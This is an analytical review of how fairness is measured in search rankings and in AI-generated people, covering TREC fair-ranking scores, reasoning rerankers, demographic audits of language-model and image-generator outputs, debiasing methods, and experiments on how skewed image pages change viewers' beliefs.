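The 2022 TREC fair-ranking task had two parts. In the first, each system produced one list of 500 Wikipedia articles per query, for the coordinator of a volunteer project. In the second, each system produced 100 lists of 20 articles per query for individual editors, so it could spread exposure across the lists. The second part also gave priority to articles that needed more work.

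Ekstrand and colleagues scored eight attributes: the region an article is about, the regions its sources come from, the gender and occupation of the person in a biography, the article's age, its popularity, the number of other languages it appears in, and the first letter of its title. (Editors often work through articles alphabetically, so titles late in the alphabet can be overlooked.) The overall score combines all eight, so popular, recent articles about women scientists from Western Africa are divided further by the remaining attributes. Counting "unknown" as a value where it applies, there are over 11 million combinations, or cells.

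The labels vary in quality. Nearly all biographies have a recorded gender, but only 74% of the people in Wikidata, the database that supplied the labels, have a recorded citizenship. Software inferred where sources came from, which is difficult even for people. Assessors agreed on the country of 85 of the 101 publishers that more than one of them judged.

Five teams submitted 27 runs (sets of results) to the first part. AWRF ranged from 0.44 to 0.52, with higher being fairer, and nDCG from 0.52 to 0.72. (Normalized DCG, or nDCG, divides the DCG of a list by the highest possible value, so 1 is ideal.) The official score multiplies the two. This table shows four of the runs, with their places among all 27:

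| Run | nDCG | AWRF, all attributes | Official score | Official score, gender only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tmt5 | 0.724 | 0.499 | 0.363 (1st) | 0.680 (1st) |
| UoGRelvOnlyT1 | 0.604 | 0.525 | 0.325 (joint 2nd) | 0.527 (joint 13th) |
| 0mt5 | 0.622 | 0.478 | 0.299 (5th) | 0.583 (2nd) |
| ans_bm25 | 0.566 | 0.472 | 0.271 (13th) | 0.532 (8th) |

The winning run came first more because of its relevance than its fairness. A run that tied for the highest AWRF seems, from its name, to have ranked by relevance alone, so the teams' attempts to improve fairness had no obvious advantage on this measure. The confidence intervals for first and second place also overlap (0.326 to 0.397 and 0.284 to 0.372).

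The choice of groups changed the order of the systems considerably, and only the winner kept its place on every attribute. UoGRelvOnlyT1 had a higher AWRF than ans_bm25 when all the attributes were combined, but ans_bm25 was fairer on gender alone. Dividing the gender scores by nDCG gives approximate AWRFs of 0.87 for UoGRelvOnlyT1 and 0.94 for ans_bm25.

For the second part, two teams submitted 11 runs, which the organisers scored by expected exposure loss, where lower is better. The best run had a loss of 1.12. Its team chose rankings from a pool while tracking the exposure each group had received. The same team's relevance-only run had a loss of 2.22, so deliberately varying the lists seems to have helped here. A run called tmt5_e, apparently related to the winner of the first part, came tenth with 3.40. It had the highest score for giving exposure to relevant articles, but it concentrated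 that exposure too heavily.

The number of cells affects the two parts in opposite ways, and neither effect measures how the system treats people. Combining all eight attributes makes AWRF look much worse than it does for any one of them. Expected exposure loss falls instead, because it squares the gap in each cell, and splitting a gap among many cells makes the sum of squares smaller. The best run's loss was 15.2 for gender alone and 1.12 for all eight attributes combined.

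### Six rerankers and one flat score

A reranker improves the order of a list of results that a search engine has found. Some newer rerankers are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before judging relevance. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) compares three of these (Rank1, Qwen3-Reranker and ReasonRank) with three rerankers that don't reason (MonoT5, RankZephyr and RankLLaMA) on the 2022 TREC data. All six have at most eight billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models available in late 2026.

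Each reranker reordered the top 500 articles from each of several starting lists. Two lists came from BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. One used the original keywords, and the other used a query that a language model had rewritten as natural text. Other lists came from a neural search model, alone or combined with BM25. Another, the "oracle" list, used the correct relevance labels to put mostly relevant articles at the top. Samuel and colleagues scored only the first ten articles of each result.

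Relevance ranged from an nDCG of 0.247 for BM25 with keywords to 1.000 for two rerankers starting from the oracle list, while AWRF stayed between 0.333 and 0.353. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness, and that rerankers preserve the fairness of the list they start from. They suggest this is because all six rerankers learned only from relevance judgements, and because an article's text often doesn't mention attributes such as location.

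A statistical test supported the claim that reranking left AWRF unchanged, but the test was lenient. It counted two methods as equivalent if their AWRFs differed by less than 0.05. Average scores in the study span only 0.020, so almost any two methods could pass. The test would be informative if fair and unfair lists typically differed by much more than 0.05, but with ten articles and 11 million cells they may not.

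### How high could the score go?

Samuel and colleagues don't report the highest AWRF that ten articles could reach. A simplified case shows why it matters. Suppose the target has 100 equal cells, and the ten articles have equal attention weights and each belong to a different cell. No list of ten could cover the target better. The observed distribution p gives 0.1 to each of ten cells, the reference r gives 0.01 to all 100, and their average m is 0.055 in the ten occupied cells and 0.005 in the other 90. With base-2 logarithms,

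KL(p‖m) = log₂(0.1 / 0.055) = 0.862

KL(r‖m) = 0.1 × log₂(0.01 / 0.055) + 0.9 × log₂(0.01 / 0.005) = 0.654

JS = ½ (0.862 + 0.654) = 0.758

The best possible AWRF is therefore 0.24. Using TREC's attention weights instead of equal ones lowers it slightly. If all ten articles came from one cell, AWRF would be 0.04, so every list scores between 0.04 and 0.24. With 500 equally weighted articles, five from each cell would match the target exactly and score 1.

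This calculation depends on how JS divergence is defined. Ekstrand and colleagues define AWRF as one minus the JS divergence, without a square root, and give its range as 0 to 1, which implies base-2 logarithms. Taking the square root would lower the maximum score in the example to 0.13. With natural logarithms, no list could score below 0.31, and all the rerankers' scores would be very close to that minimum.

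The real cells are far from equal, and one article can count partly towards several of them, for instance when its sources come from different regions. This is how the measured scores can exceed 0.24 despite the millions of cells. More generally, if the cells that a list reaches hold a share c of the target, the highest possible AWRF is

1 − ½ [log₂(2 / (1 + c)) + c log₂(2c / (1 + c)) + 1 − c]

| Share of the target that the list reaches | Highest possible AWRF |
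|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 17% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

A list with an AWRF of 0.35 must therefore reach at least 17% of the target. The rerankers were already close to the best possible score if ten articles could seldom reach much more than that, but they had plenty of room for improvement if ten articles could reach half of the target. Scoring a list chosen to match the target would help to settle this. The oracle list doesn't help because it is designed to be relevant rather than fair.

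The thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* traces some of the unreachable best scores for individual items to a similar cause: a system with fewer recommendation slots than items can't give them all equal exposure. Where possible, the thesis corrects such scores by rescaling them between the fairest and least fair results the system could produce. It also cites two measures that nominally run from 0 (fairest) to 1. For the same systems, one gave values from 0 to 0.04 and the other from 0.6 to 1, so the systems looked almost perfectly fair on one and moderately to very unfair on the other.

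### Testing the conclusion on single attributes

A score over many cells can also miss a large imbalance in one attribute. Suppose the 100 cells combine two genders with 50 regions. Ten articles about men and a list of five articles about men and five about women both score 0.24 if every article in a list is from a different region, because each list occupies ten cells. On gender alone, the first list would score 0.69 and the second 1. A reranker could therefore remove every article about a woman from the top ten while overall AWRF stayed the same.

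The scores for single attributes are therefore a better test. For these, Samuel and colleagues report only AWRF multiplied by nDCG, using the oracle list as the starting point. The products range from 0.72 to 0.97. This table covers the four rerankers with an nDCG above 0.97, for which the product is nearly the same as AWRF:

| Reranker | Reasoning | nDCG | All attributes | Languages | First letter | Gender | Region of sources | Region of topic |
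|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankZephyr | No | 0.972 | 0.343 | 0.921 | 0.926 | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.801 |
| ReasonRank | Yes | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.941 | 0.937 | 0.926 | 0.864 | 0.820 |
| MonoT5 | No | 1.000 | 0.345 | 0.959 | 0.952 | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.827 |
| Rank1 | Yes | 0.996 | 0.346 | 0.952 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.887 | 0.829 |

The same rankings score about 0.35 overall and 0.80 or more on each attribute shown. Both figures are correct, so an overall score of 0.35 doesn't mean the rankings were 65% unfair.

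Samuel and colleagues read these results as slightly favouring the reasoning models. ReasonRank beats RankZephyr in every column, but RankZephyr's figures include a penalty of about 3% for relevance. Without that penalty, the two are level on gender and RankZephyr is slightly ahead on everything else. Rank1 and MonoT5 differ by more than 0.02 only on gender, where Rank1 is ahead by almost 0.04. That single gap is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the two models also differ in size and training. The finding that reasoning makes no consistent difference therefore holds up reasonably well, at least for these models.

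The claim that rerankers preserve the fairness of their starting list looks less secure. The oracle list scored 0.868 on gender with an nDCG of 0.886, and dividing the first by the second gives an AWRF of about 0.98. After reranking by the four models in the table, the implied AWRF was between 0.90 and 0.94. These estimates are rough, because dividing averages gives more weight to queries with better relevance. But the fall of 0.04 to 0.08 is several times the whole range of the overall scores.

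Every reranker scored lowest on the region of an article's topic. Samuel and colleagues' explanation is that articles often lack this information, which is plausible, but the number of categories probably contributes too. If the target were spread evenly among the 20 regions, ten articles from ten different regions could score at most 0.69, whereas ten articles could score over 0.99 with three evenly weighted language categories. The real targets are less even, which raises the limit for regions, but differences in raw scores between attributes still partly reflect how finely the organisers divided them. The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, because occupation has 32 and still scored higher than region. However, most articles aren't biographies, so they share the "unknown" occupation category.

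## Audits of generated people

Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) report in *EquiSteer* that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a woman in 3% of 1,000 pictures of a chief executive. Zheng and colleagues had six language models invent American chief executives, and at least 77% were women. Women hold 33.0% of these jobs in the United States, so the image generator underrepresented women and the language models overrepresented them, both by a wide margin. The direction of the gap can also change with the job, the prompt and the reference.

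### Jobs in stories and profiles

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, to write the opening of a story about someone in each of 106 jobs. Each model wrote 75 openings per job, or 7,950 in all. The prompt asked for the main character's full name, and a program inferred gender from it. The program matched human labels on 98.77% of 3,000 stories. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 jobs, while men did in only five. The models' share of men was on average 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics.

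Chen and colleagues also ranked the jobs from most male to most female. For all ten models, the ranking was slightly closer to people's stereotypes, taken from a 2003 rating study, than to the actual workforce. GPT-4o put about 78% of pairs of jobs in the same order as the stereotypes and 77% in the same order as the workforce. The widest difference, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was 73% against 67%. The labour statistics also combine some jobs that the ratings keep separate, such as writers and authors, which may lower the agreement with the workforce a little. This is only weak evidence that models follow stereotypes more than reality. The models did keep roughly the usual order of jobs while moving most of them towards women.

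*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audited race as well as gender in over 1.5 million generated profiles of workers in 41 jobs. The profiles came from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. (The stated design of 10,000 profiles per job from three of the models and 1,000 from the fourth would give only about 1.27 million.) A one-line prompt asked for a profile of someone in a given job in the United States. The models filled in a form that included gender and ethnicity, so the audit did not need a classifier to infer them. The reference distribution came from US labour statistics for 2023.

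Averaged over jobs and models, the White share of generated workers was 31 percentage points below the White share of the workforce, and the Black share was 9 points below. The Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. The gaps were much larger in some jobs. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, and the Asian share of Mistral's biologists was 87 points too high.

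Some of the White shortfall comes from overlap between the categories. When categories don't overlap, the gaps between two distributions add up to zero, but these four add up to −11. The labour statistics can count one worker as both White and Hispanic, whereas the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of the people they generated. If a model labelled such a worker only as Hispanic, the comparison would show a missing White worker even if the model had matched the workforce. This overlap could explain a third or more of the 31-point White shortfall. It probably explains much less of the 9-point gap for Black workers, which is also larger in proportion because their share was small to begin with. Many jobs had almost no Black workers.

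The models also varied gender far less than the real workforce does. In at least half of the jobs, DeepSeek and Mistral gave essentially every profile the same gender. Of the 164 combinations of job and model, 27 had the opposite majority from the workforce, and in 20 of those, women were the majority in a mostly male job. For example, women are 23% of American chefs but were between 59% and 100% of the generated chefs.

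Gemini's results show why evaluators need to score variety and accuracy separately. The audit measures variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when people are spread more evenly across groups. Gemini's racial mix scored 1.26, almost as high as the workforce's 1.32. Yet Gemini underrepresented White workers by 44 points in a typical job, more than the other three models did.

For gender, even the direction of the average error is unclear. In a job with a typical share of women, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral generated 7 to 11 points too many women, while Gemini generated 8 points too few. But Gemini also reversed a job's real majority most often, for instance by making 78% of engineers women when the true share is 15%. Pooling all four models gave an estimate of 6 points too few women, although the separate estimates for three of them showed too many.

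### The same model at four stages of training

Chen and colleagues suspected that the surplus of women comes from post-training, the stages in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. They noted that GPT-2 XL, which was released before such training was common, made 82% of its main characters men. That comparison is weak because GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and data.

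*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) makes a better comparison by using OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The first copy is the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The later copies come after fine-tuning on example conversations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

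The researchers generated 9,600 stories about people in 15 jobs, using prompts that gave each person's job and education but not their gender. Another language model then identified each character's gender. On stories whose prompts had stated the gender, it was correct 90.5% of the time.

After the first, second and third stages, the odds of a female character were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those in the base model. For a job in which half of the base model's characters were women, the share of women would rise to about 70%, 73% and 76%. There is good evidence of an increase over the base model, but only weak evidence that each later stage added to it, because the uncertainty intervals for the three stages overlap heavily.

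Some of the first increase may also come from a change of prompt. The base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the beginning of a first-person text to continue, whereas they instructed the later versions to write about someone. In a preliminary test, the base model already produced a higher share of women than in the labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 jobs, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing skew.

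The training didn't remove the differences between jobs. Across all the stages, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and only 0.006 times as high for carpenters. The fine-tuning data doesn't explain the shift. It contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, but the people it mentioned in the 15 jobs were mostly men. These results come from one seven-billion-parameter model, so other developers' training could have different effects.

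### AP-Bench

AP-Bench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, uses newer models and covers twelve places instead of only the United States. This table gives the JS divergence from population shares for the half of its 51,840 outputs whose prompts told the model to state the character's identity. The last column gives the divergence from equal shares.

| Model | Race | Religion | Sexual orientation | Overall | Overall, equal shares |
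|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.380 | 0.231 | 0.913 | 0.508 | 0.462 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.564 | 0.244 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.486 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.821 | 0.556 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.264 | 0.933 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.574 | 0.344 | 0.901 | 0.606 | 0.536 |

The ranking of the models by distance from the population depends on the attribute. Gemini 3.5 Flash is closest on race and religion but second furthest on sexual orientation, where GPT-5.6 is closest.

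Sexual orientation raises the overall scores a lot. JS divergence in bits can't exceed total variation distance, so Claude Sonnet 5's score of 0.933 means that at most about 7% of its characters were heterosexual. GPT-5.6's score is lower, but it still means that at most about a quarter of its characters were. In the six places with data, 94% to 98% of residents are heterosexual. Writers rarely mention that a character is straight, so asking the models to state the orientation may push them towards other answers.

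Changing the reference to equal shares lowers every overall score by only 0.04 to 0.07, but it changes the scores for individual combinations of place, job, format and attribute by an average of 0.279 to 0.355. The overall changes are smaller because increases and decreases in the individual scores mostly cancel out.

The same texts can score very differently depending on the expected distribution. If a model made every character in Egypt Muslim, its score for religion would be 0.02 against the population, which is 95% Muslim, and 0.69 against seven equal shares. If it also made every character in the United States bisexual, its score for orientation would be 0.90 against the population and 0.55 against four equal shares. Switching from the population to equal shares would make the model look much worse on religion and much better on orientation.

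Changing the reference would also alter many pass-or-fail decisions. Zheng and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Between 12.8% and 40.0% of the combinations, weighted as in the overall score, changed result, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

### The simulated baseline

Zheng and colleagues simulated what a perfectly matched model would score on samples this small by drawing imaginary characters at random from the population shares. They repeated the simulation 20,000 times for each model, using the same 228 combinations, numbers of labelled texts and averaging method as for the real results. The typical simulated score was 0.027 or 0.028, and 99% were below about 0.033. The lowest real score was 0.508, so small samples can't explain the results.

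The simulation takes the labels and the population figures as correct, so it can't detect errors in either. Zheng and colleagues tested the labels separately by changing some at random or in an unfavourable direction. With a fifth of the labels changed, the overall scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. Label errors of that size could easily change the order of the models, but they wouldn't bring any model close to the baseline.

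### What models write when nobody asks

Texts written without a request for these attributes rarely stated any except gender, so the scores in the table don't describe what models write by default. In those texts, the models' distances from the population on gender ranged from 0.116 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.291 for GPT-5.6. A model whose characters were all women would score about 0.31.

Zheng and colleagues then tested directly whether asking changes the answer. They generated 6,480 new character sketches for three jobs (nurse, engineer and chief executive) in four countries. The prompts asked for none of the attributes, one of them, or all four. This table shows the share of women, with 180 sketches behind each figure:

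| Model | No attributes requested | Gender only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88.3% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 47.8% | 67.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.1% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.8% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 56.7% | 78.9% | 86.1% |

Asking for gender lowered the share of women among Gemini's characters and raised it among Qwen's. An evaluator who used only the first column would call Qwen the most balanced model, while one who used only the second would choose Gemini. The provider may explain some of Qwen's change, because its answers came from two providers in proportions that varied between prompts. All of Gemini's answers came from one provider. Because the two models shifted in opposite directions, no single correction could turn the results for one kind of prompt into results for another.

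Asking for several attributes at once changed some of the answers. For each attribute, Zheng and colleagues compared the answers when the prompt asked for it alone with the answers when it asked for all four. The JS divergence between the two ranged from almost zero for Claude Sonnet 5's genders to 0.449 for Qwen's religions. With only 15 sketches per combination, chance would produce some divergence, but not 0.449. The divergence for Claude Sonnet 5's sexual orientations was 0.009, so its very high AP-Bench score doesn't come from combining four requests in one prompt.

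### Choosing a target for images

*Who Defines Fairness?* tests its method, target-based prompting, on 6,600 pictures from 36 prompts, 30 of which name a job. Most of the tests used Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion. Software estimated skin tone from the colour of each face.

Without any correction, the same generator skewed toward lighter skin for some prompts and darker skin for others. For high-status jobs such as doctor, 69% of the pictures showed people with the second-lightest of six skin types, and under 2% showed either of the two darkest. For low-status jobs, over 48% showed one of the two darkest types. Prompts for "a smiling person" produced mostly light skin, while prompts for "a person suspected of a crime" tended to produce darker skin.

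Target-based prompting decides in advance how many pictures each group should get and names the group in the prompt. This table compares it with three other methods, using squared distance from an equal split between light, medium and dark skin:

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
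| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| No correction | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |

(The skin types reported for high-status jobs imply an uncorrected error of at least 0.22, so the figure of 0.179 looks too low.)

Fair Diffusion reduced the average error by a third but nearly doubled the error for low-status jobs, which the average alone doesn't show. It pushed the pictures towards darker skin, which the generator already drew often for those jobs.

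EntiGen and ITI-GEN did worse than no correction. The paper attributes this to captions in the training data, which often mention dark skin but seldom light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect and asking for light skin has little. That is plausible, but the comparison also depends on the generator and the attribute. In the tests by Jung and colleagues described earlier, ITI-GEN was one of the best methods at balancing gender, age and race.

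### Equal averages and unequal results

Gaintseva and colleagues propose EquiSteer, a method that changes the signals inside the generator that carry the prompt's words into the picture. It first checks whether the prompt specifies a gender. If not, it removes the existing gender signal, picks man or woman at random, and adds the signal for that choice.

The study generated 1,000 pictures for each of eight jobs and labelled them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The reference distribution was an even split. The table shows results for five of the jobs, and its last row gives the average gap for all eight. TEI is another method that needs no retraining.

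| Measure | No correction | Fair Diffusion | TEI | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women among chief executives | 3.0% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 48.3% |
| Women among pilots | 15.0% | 73.9% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Women among technicians | 0.7% | 55.3% | 16.4% | 37.5% |
| Men among teachers | 22.2% | 20.5% | 49.2% | 42.1% |
| Men among nurses | 0.7% | 16.2% | 3.9% | 43.2% |
| Average gap from 50%, in points | 40.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.1 |

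Fair Diffusion and TEI have the same average gap but fail on different occupations. Fair Diffusion made most pilots women and did not increase the share of male teachers. TEI came close to an even split for teachers but left nurses almost entirely female. EquiSteer has the smallest average gap by a wide margin, although TEI did better on teachers and Fair Diffusion did better on technicians.

A test of EquiSteer's components shows that a parity score can improve while the model gets worse at following prompts that state a gender. With only the step that adds a gender signal, the average gap was 16.5 points. Removing the existing signal first reduced the gap to 9.5 points, but prompts that asked for a man then produced one only 73% of the time, down from 88%. An evaluator who tested only prompts without a stated gender would have missed this drop. Adding the initial check on the prompt raised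 the rate to 99.5% and reduced the gap to 5.1 points.

Gaintseva and colleagues also corrected four attributes at once on SDXL, a newer generator:

| Attribute | No correction | Corrected alone | Corrected with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.012 |
| Age | 0.276 | 0.115 | 0.158 |
| Body type | 0.317 | 0.220 | 0.162 |

The combined correction helped gender and body type but gave up part of the improvement on age. (Race, the fourth attribute, had gaps of 0.042 alone and 0.047 with the others, but the uncorrected figures for race differ between the two tests.)

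Two people labelled 600 of the pictures by hand, and Gaintseva and colleagues used the agreement between these labels and GPT-4o's to justify using GPT-4o as a second evaluator. For every attribute, EquiSteer's improvement was at least as large with GPT-4o's labels as with CLIP's. The difference was greatest for race and eyeglasses, where CLIP often failed to recognise some categories. The labelling method therefore affects the size of the measured improvement, but in this case not its direction.

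### Five scores for the same pictures

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) is useful because it reports several scores side by side. In its method, GPT-4o rewrites each prompt using a database of about 1,200 statements about stereotypes and cultures. GPT-4o then rates the new prompt, and the program accepts it if the rating is high enough and the meaning is close to the original. This loop never measures each group's share of the people in the pictures, so an accepted prompt may not bring those shares closer to equal. In one test, the divergence for race rose sharply after the third rewrite.

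The test set has 100 prompts covering 50 jobs, with ten pictures per prompt. This table compares the changes in racial balance with those from an earlier method, MinorityPrompt. Bias-P measures the skew within each prompt, and Bias-W measures the skew across all the pictures. ENS is an effective number of groups, which is higher when people are spread more evenly across groups. ICAD is another fairness score from earlier research.

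| Score | Better when | MinorityPrompt | KG-FairDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-P | Lower | −0.005 | −0.037 |
| Bias-W | Lower | −0.004 | −0.140 |
| KL from equal shares | Lower | −0.028 | −0.823 |
| ENS | Higher | +0.03 | +1.56 |
| ICAD | Higher | +0.41 | −0.40 |

KG-FairDiff does much better on four of the scores and worse on the fifth. Two of the four, KL from equal shares and ENS, depend only on entropy, so they measure the same improvement, and counting both overstates how much the scores agree. If ENS has its usual definition, the changes in these two scores together imply that the effective number of racial groups rose from about 1.2 to 2.8, which is a real improvement.

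The software also detected 395 fewer faces after KG-FairDiff rewrote the prompts, but 123 more with MinorityPrompt. The shares include only detected faces, so if the new prompts made some groups' faces harder to detect than others', part of the measured change could come from the missing faces.

Bias-P and Bias-W can also move in opposite directions. In a separate comparison, PreciseDebias reduced the gender skew of the whole set by 0.03 but raised the average skew within each prompt by 0.24. This can happen if a method writes a single gender into each prompt, because opposite skews in different jobs cancel out in the full set. In the same comparison, KG-FairDiff reduced the skew of the whole set by 0.07 and raised the average skew within prompts by 0.01.

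The results also depended on the generator. *KG-FairDiff* tested eight and reports that the method worsened the results on two, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro. It attributes this to safety filters and to conflicts between the cultural details added to the prompts.

### Balanced shares and stereotyped people

A set of characters can match its target exactly and still be full of stereotypes. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, address part of this problem by scoring the links between attributes instead of the shares. They had twelve models from OpenAI and Mistral brainstorm 10,000 personas each, and measured how strongly gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation and names went together with job, education, social class and interests. Their measure is Cramér's V:

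V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of personas, and χ² measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the two attributes were unrelated. The value m is one less than the number of categories in the attribute with fewer categories. V runs from 0 for no link to 1 for the strongest possible link.

Suppose a model writes about 100 nurses and 100 engineers, and half of the 200 people are women. If half of the nurses and half of the engineers are women, V is 0. If all the nurses are women and all the engineers are men, V is 1, although the overall share of women is the same.

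Cao and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not consistently fairer, and that some links weakened in one release and returned in a later one. Combinations of attributes could show strong links even when each attribute looked fair alone. The researchers prompted the models for 20 "diverse" profiles at a time, which encouraged and allowed them to balance each list, so the links may be stronger when people request one character at a time.

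Cramér's V doesn't require census data, but it still assumes a reference in which the attributes should be unrelated. The real workforce doesn't meet that standard. If women make up 15% of the workers in one job and 85% in another job of the same size, V is 0.7. A model that reproduced those shares exactly would score badly on V even though it matched labour statistics.

Gadhia and colleagues also tested how stories describe their characters, which shares and links between attributes do not measure. They used another 9,600 stories whose prompts stated the character's gender, with women making up half by design, and measured how much the stories for the same prompt differed in content. In the base model, the stories about women were more varied than those about men. After each of the three post-training stages, the stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than in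 the base model. The stories about women were 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, but not clearly more varied than in the base model after the other two. By the end, the stories about women were less varied than those about men.

Portrayals can also be more equal than reality even when the shares are badly skewed. In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries. In the labour statistics for those jobs, the median gap was $7,592 a year in favour of men.

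## Experiments and surveys with people who see the outputs

A divergence score rates a page 40 percentage points from its target as worse than one 20 points away. If the concern is how such pages affect the people who see them, the larger gap should also change those people's beliefs or choices more. Experiments can test this, and most of the relevant ones have used pictures of people at work.

### Beliefs about jobs after an image search

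Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans on a crowdsourcing site what percentage of the workers in various jobs are women. The answers were fairly accurate, with the true shares explaining about 72% of their variation. Two weeks later, the same people looked at a page of up to eight pictures for each job, in which the researchers had set the mix of men and women, and then answered again straight away. With all shares written as fractions, the second answers fitted this line:

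later estimate = 0.07 + 0.80 × earlier estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the pictures

Someone who first said 30% would be expected to say 32% after seeing a page with 10% women and 35% after a page with 50% women. Both are above 30% because second answers tend to move towards the middle. The 95% interval for the last coefficient is roughly 0.02 to 0.12, so the pictures had an effect, but a small one. The paper doesn't say how many people took part.

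A straight line also fits some divergences better than others. On this line, a page with 10% women shifts people's estimates four times as far as a page with 40% women, compared with a 50/50 page. Total variation distance from 50/50 is also four times as large for the 10% page, while JS divergence is about 20 times as large. This is only weak support for total variation, because Kay and colleagues assumed a straight line and didn't test a curve.

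People know quite a lot about familiar jobs, which may be why the pictures changed their views so little. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, used four jobs that few Americans would recognise, such as peruker (a wig maker). Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, looked at a page of pictures, and answered again. The mixes of men and women in the pictures came from real Google results for the word "person", which were about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey and about half men in Iceland and Finland.

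This table gives the results of two of their experiments, with 130 and 137 people. The last column treats the regression coefficients as percentage points, which fits the averages in the paper.

| Experiment | Women in the pictures | Distance from 50/50, in points | Change in the share answering "a woman", in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 40 | −3 (could be chance) |
| First | 50% | 0 | +19 |
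| Second | 10% | 40 | −11 |
| Second | 70% | 20 | +32 |

The pages furthest from 50/50 changed people's answers the least. Most participants already assumed that these workers were men, so they learned little from a page full of men. The effect of a page therefore depends on its viewers' prior beliefs, which divergence from a fixed target does not measure.

In the first experiment, participants also chose between a man and a woman for a job in each profession. The reported test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39% of the time after seeing pages with 10% women and 64% after seeing balanced pages. The difference is large, but the hiring was hypothetical and participants had almost no other information. Choices were not evenly split even after the balanced pages, which had zero divergence from 50/50.

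In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 423 Americans to search for pictures of occupations, text about occupations, or unrelated things such as apples. Each person searched for 22 items, uploaded what they found, and rated how strongly they associated occupations with women or men, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is entirely one gender, the uploaded pictures were more gendered than the uploaded texts by 0.42, but the ratings of people who searched for pictures were stronger by only 0.06. People who searched for text gave almost the same ratings as those who searched for apples, which makes sense because a text about doctors needn't mention anyone's gender. When the uploads showed or stated a gender, ratings were still stronger after pictures (0.41) than after text (0.35). The same team got similar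 results in an earlier run of the experiment, so the small effect on stated beliefs looks fairly solid. However, the experiment only compares pictures with text and doesn't test how the effect grows as a page becomes more skewed.

The participants also took an implicit association test, which uses sorting speed to measure how readily people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger link than the apple group, including three days later, but the difference between the picture and text groups could have been due to chance. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute the test's reliability. Even a real effect after three days would not show a lasting change. Kay and colleagues cite television research suggesting that the effects of repeated exposure can build up, but their own experiment exposed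 participants once and questioned them immediately.

Pictures can also change beliefs about people's ages, which the score doesn't measure. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) asked 459 Americans to estimate the average age of people in various jobs. Those who had just uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than a control group's, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher.

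Some of this gap may come from people choosing pictures that matched what they already thought. In the control group, people who believed a job was mostly done by women guessed ages 2.15 years younger. This gap was 0.84 years wider in the picture group, and that difference is probably a better guide to what the pictures added. A set of pictures could match its gender target exactly and still have this effect if the women in it looked younger than the men.

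### Experiments with generated pictures

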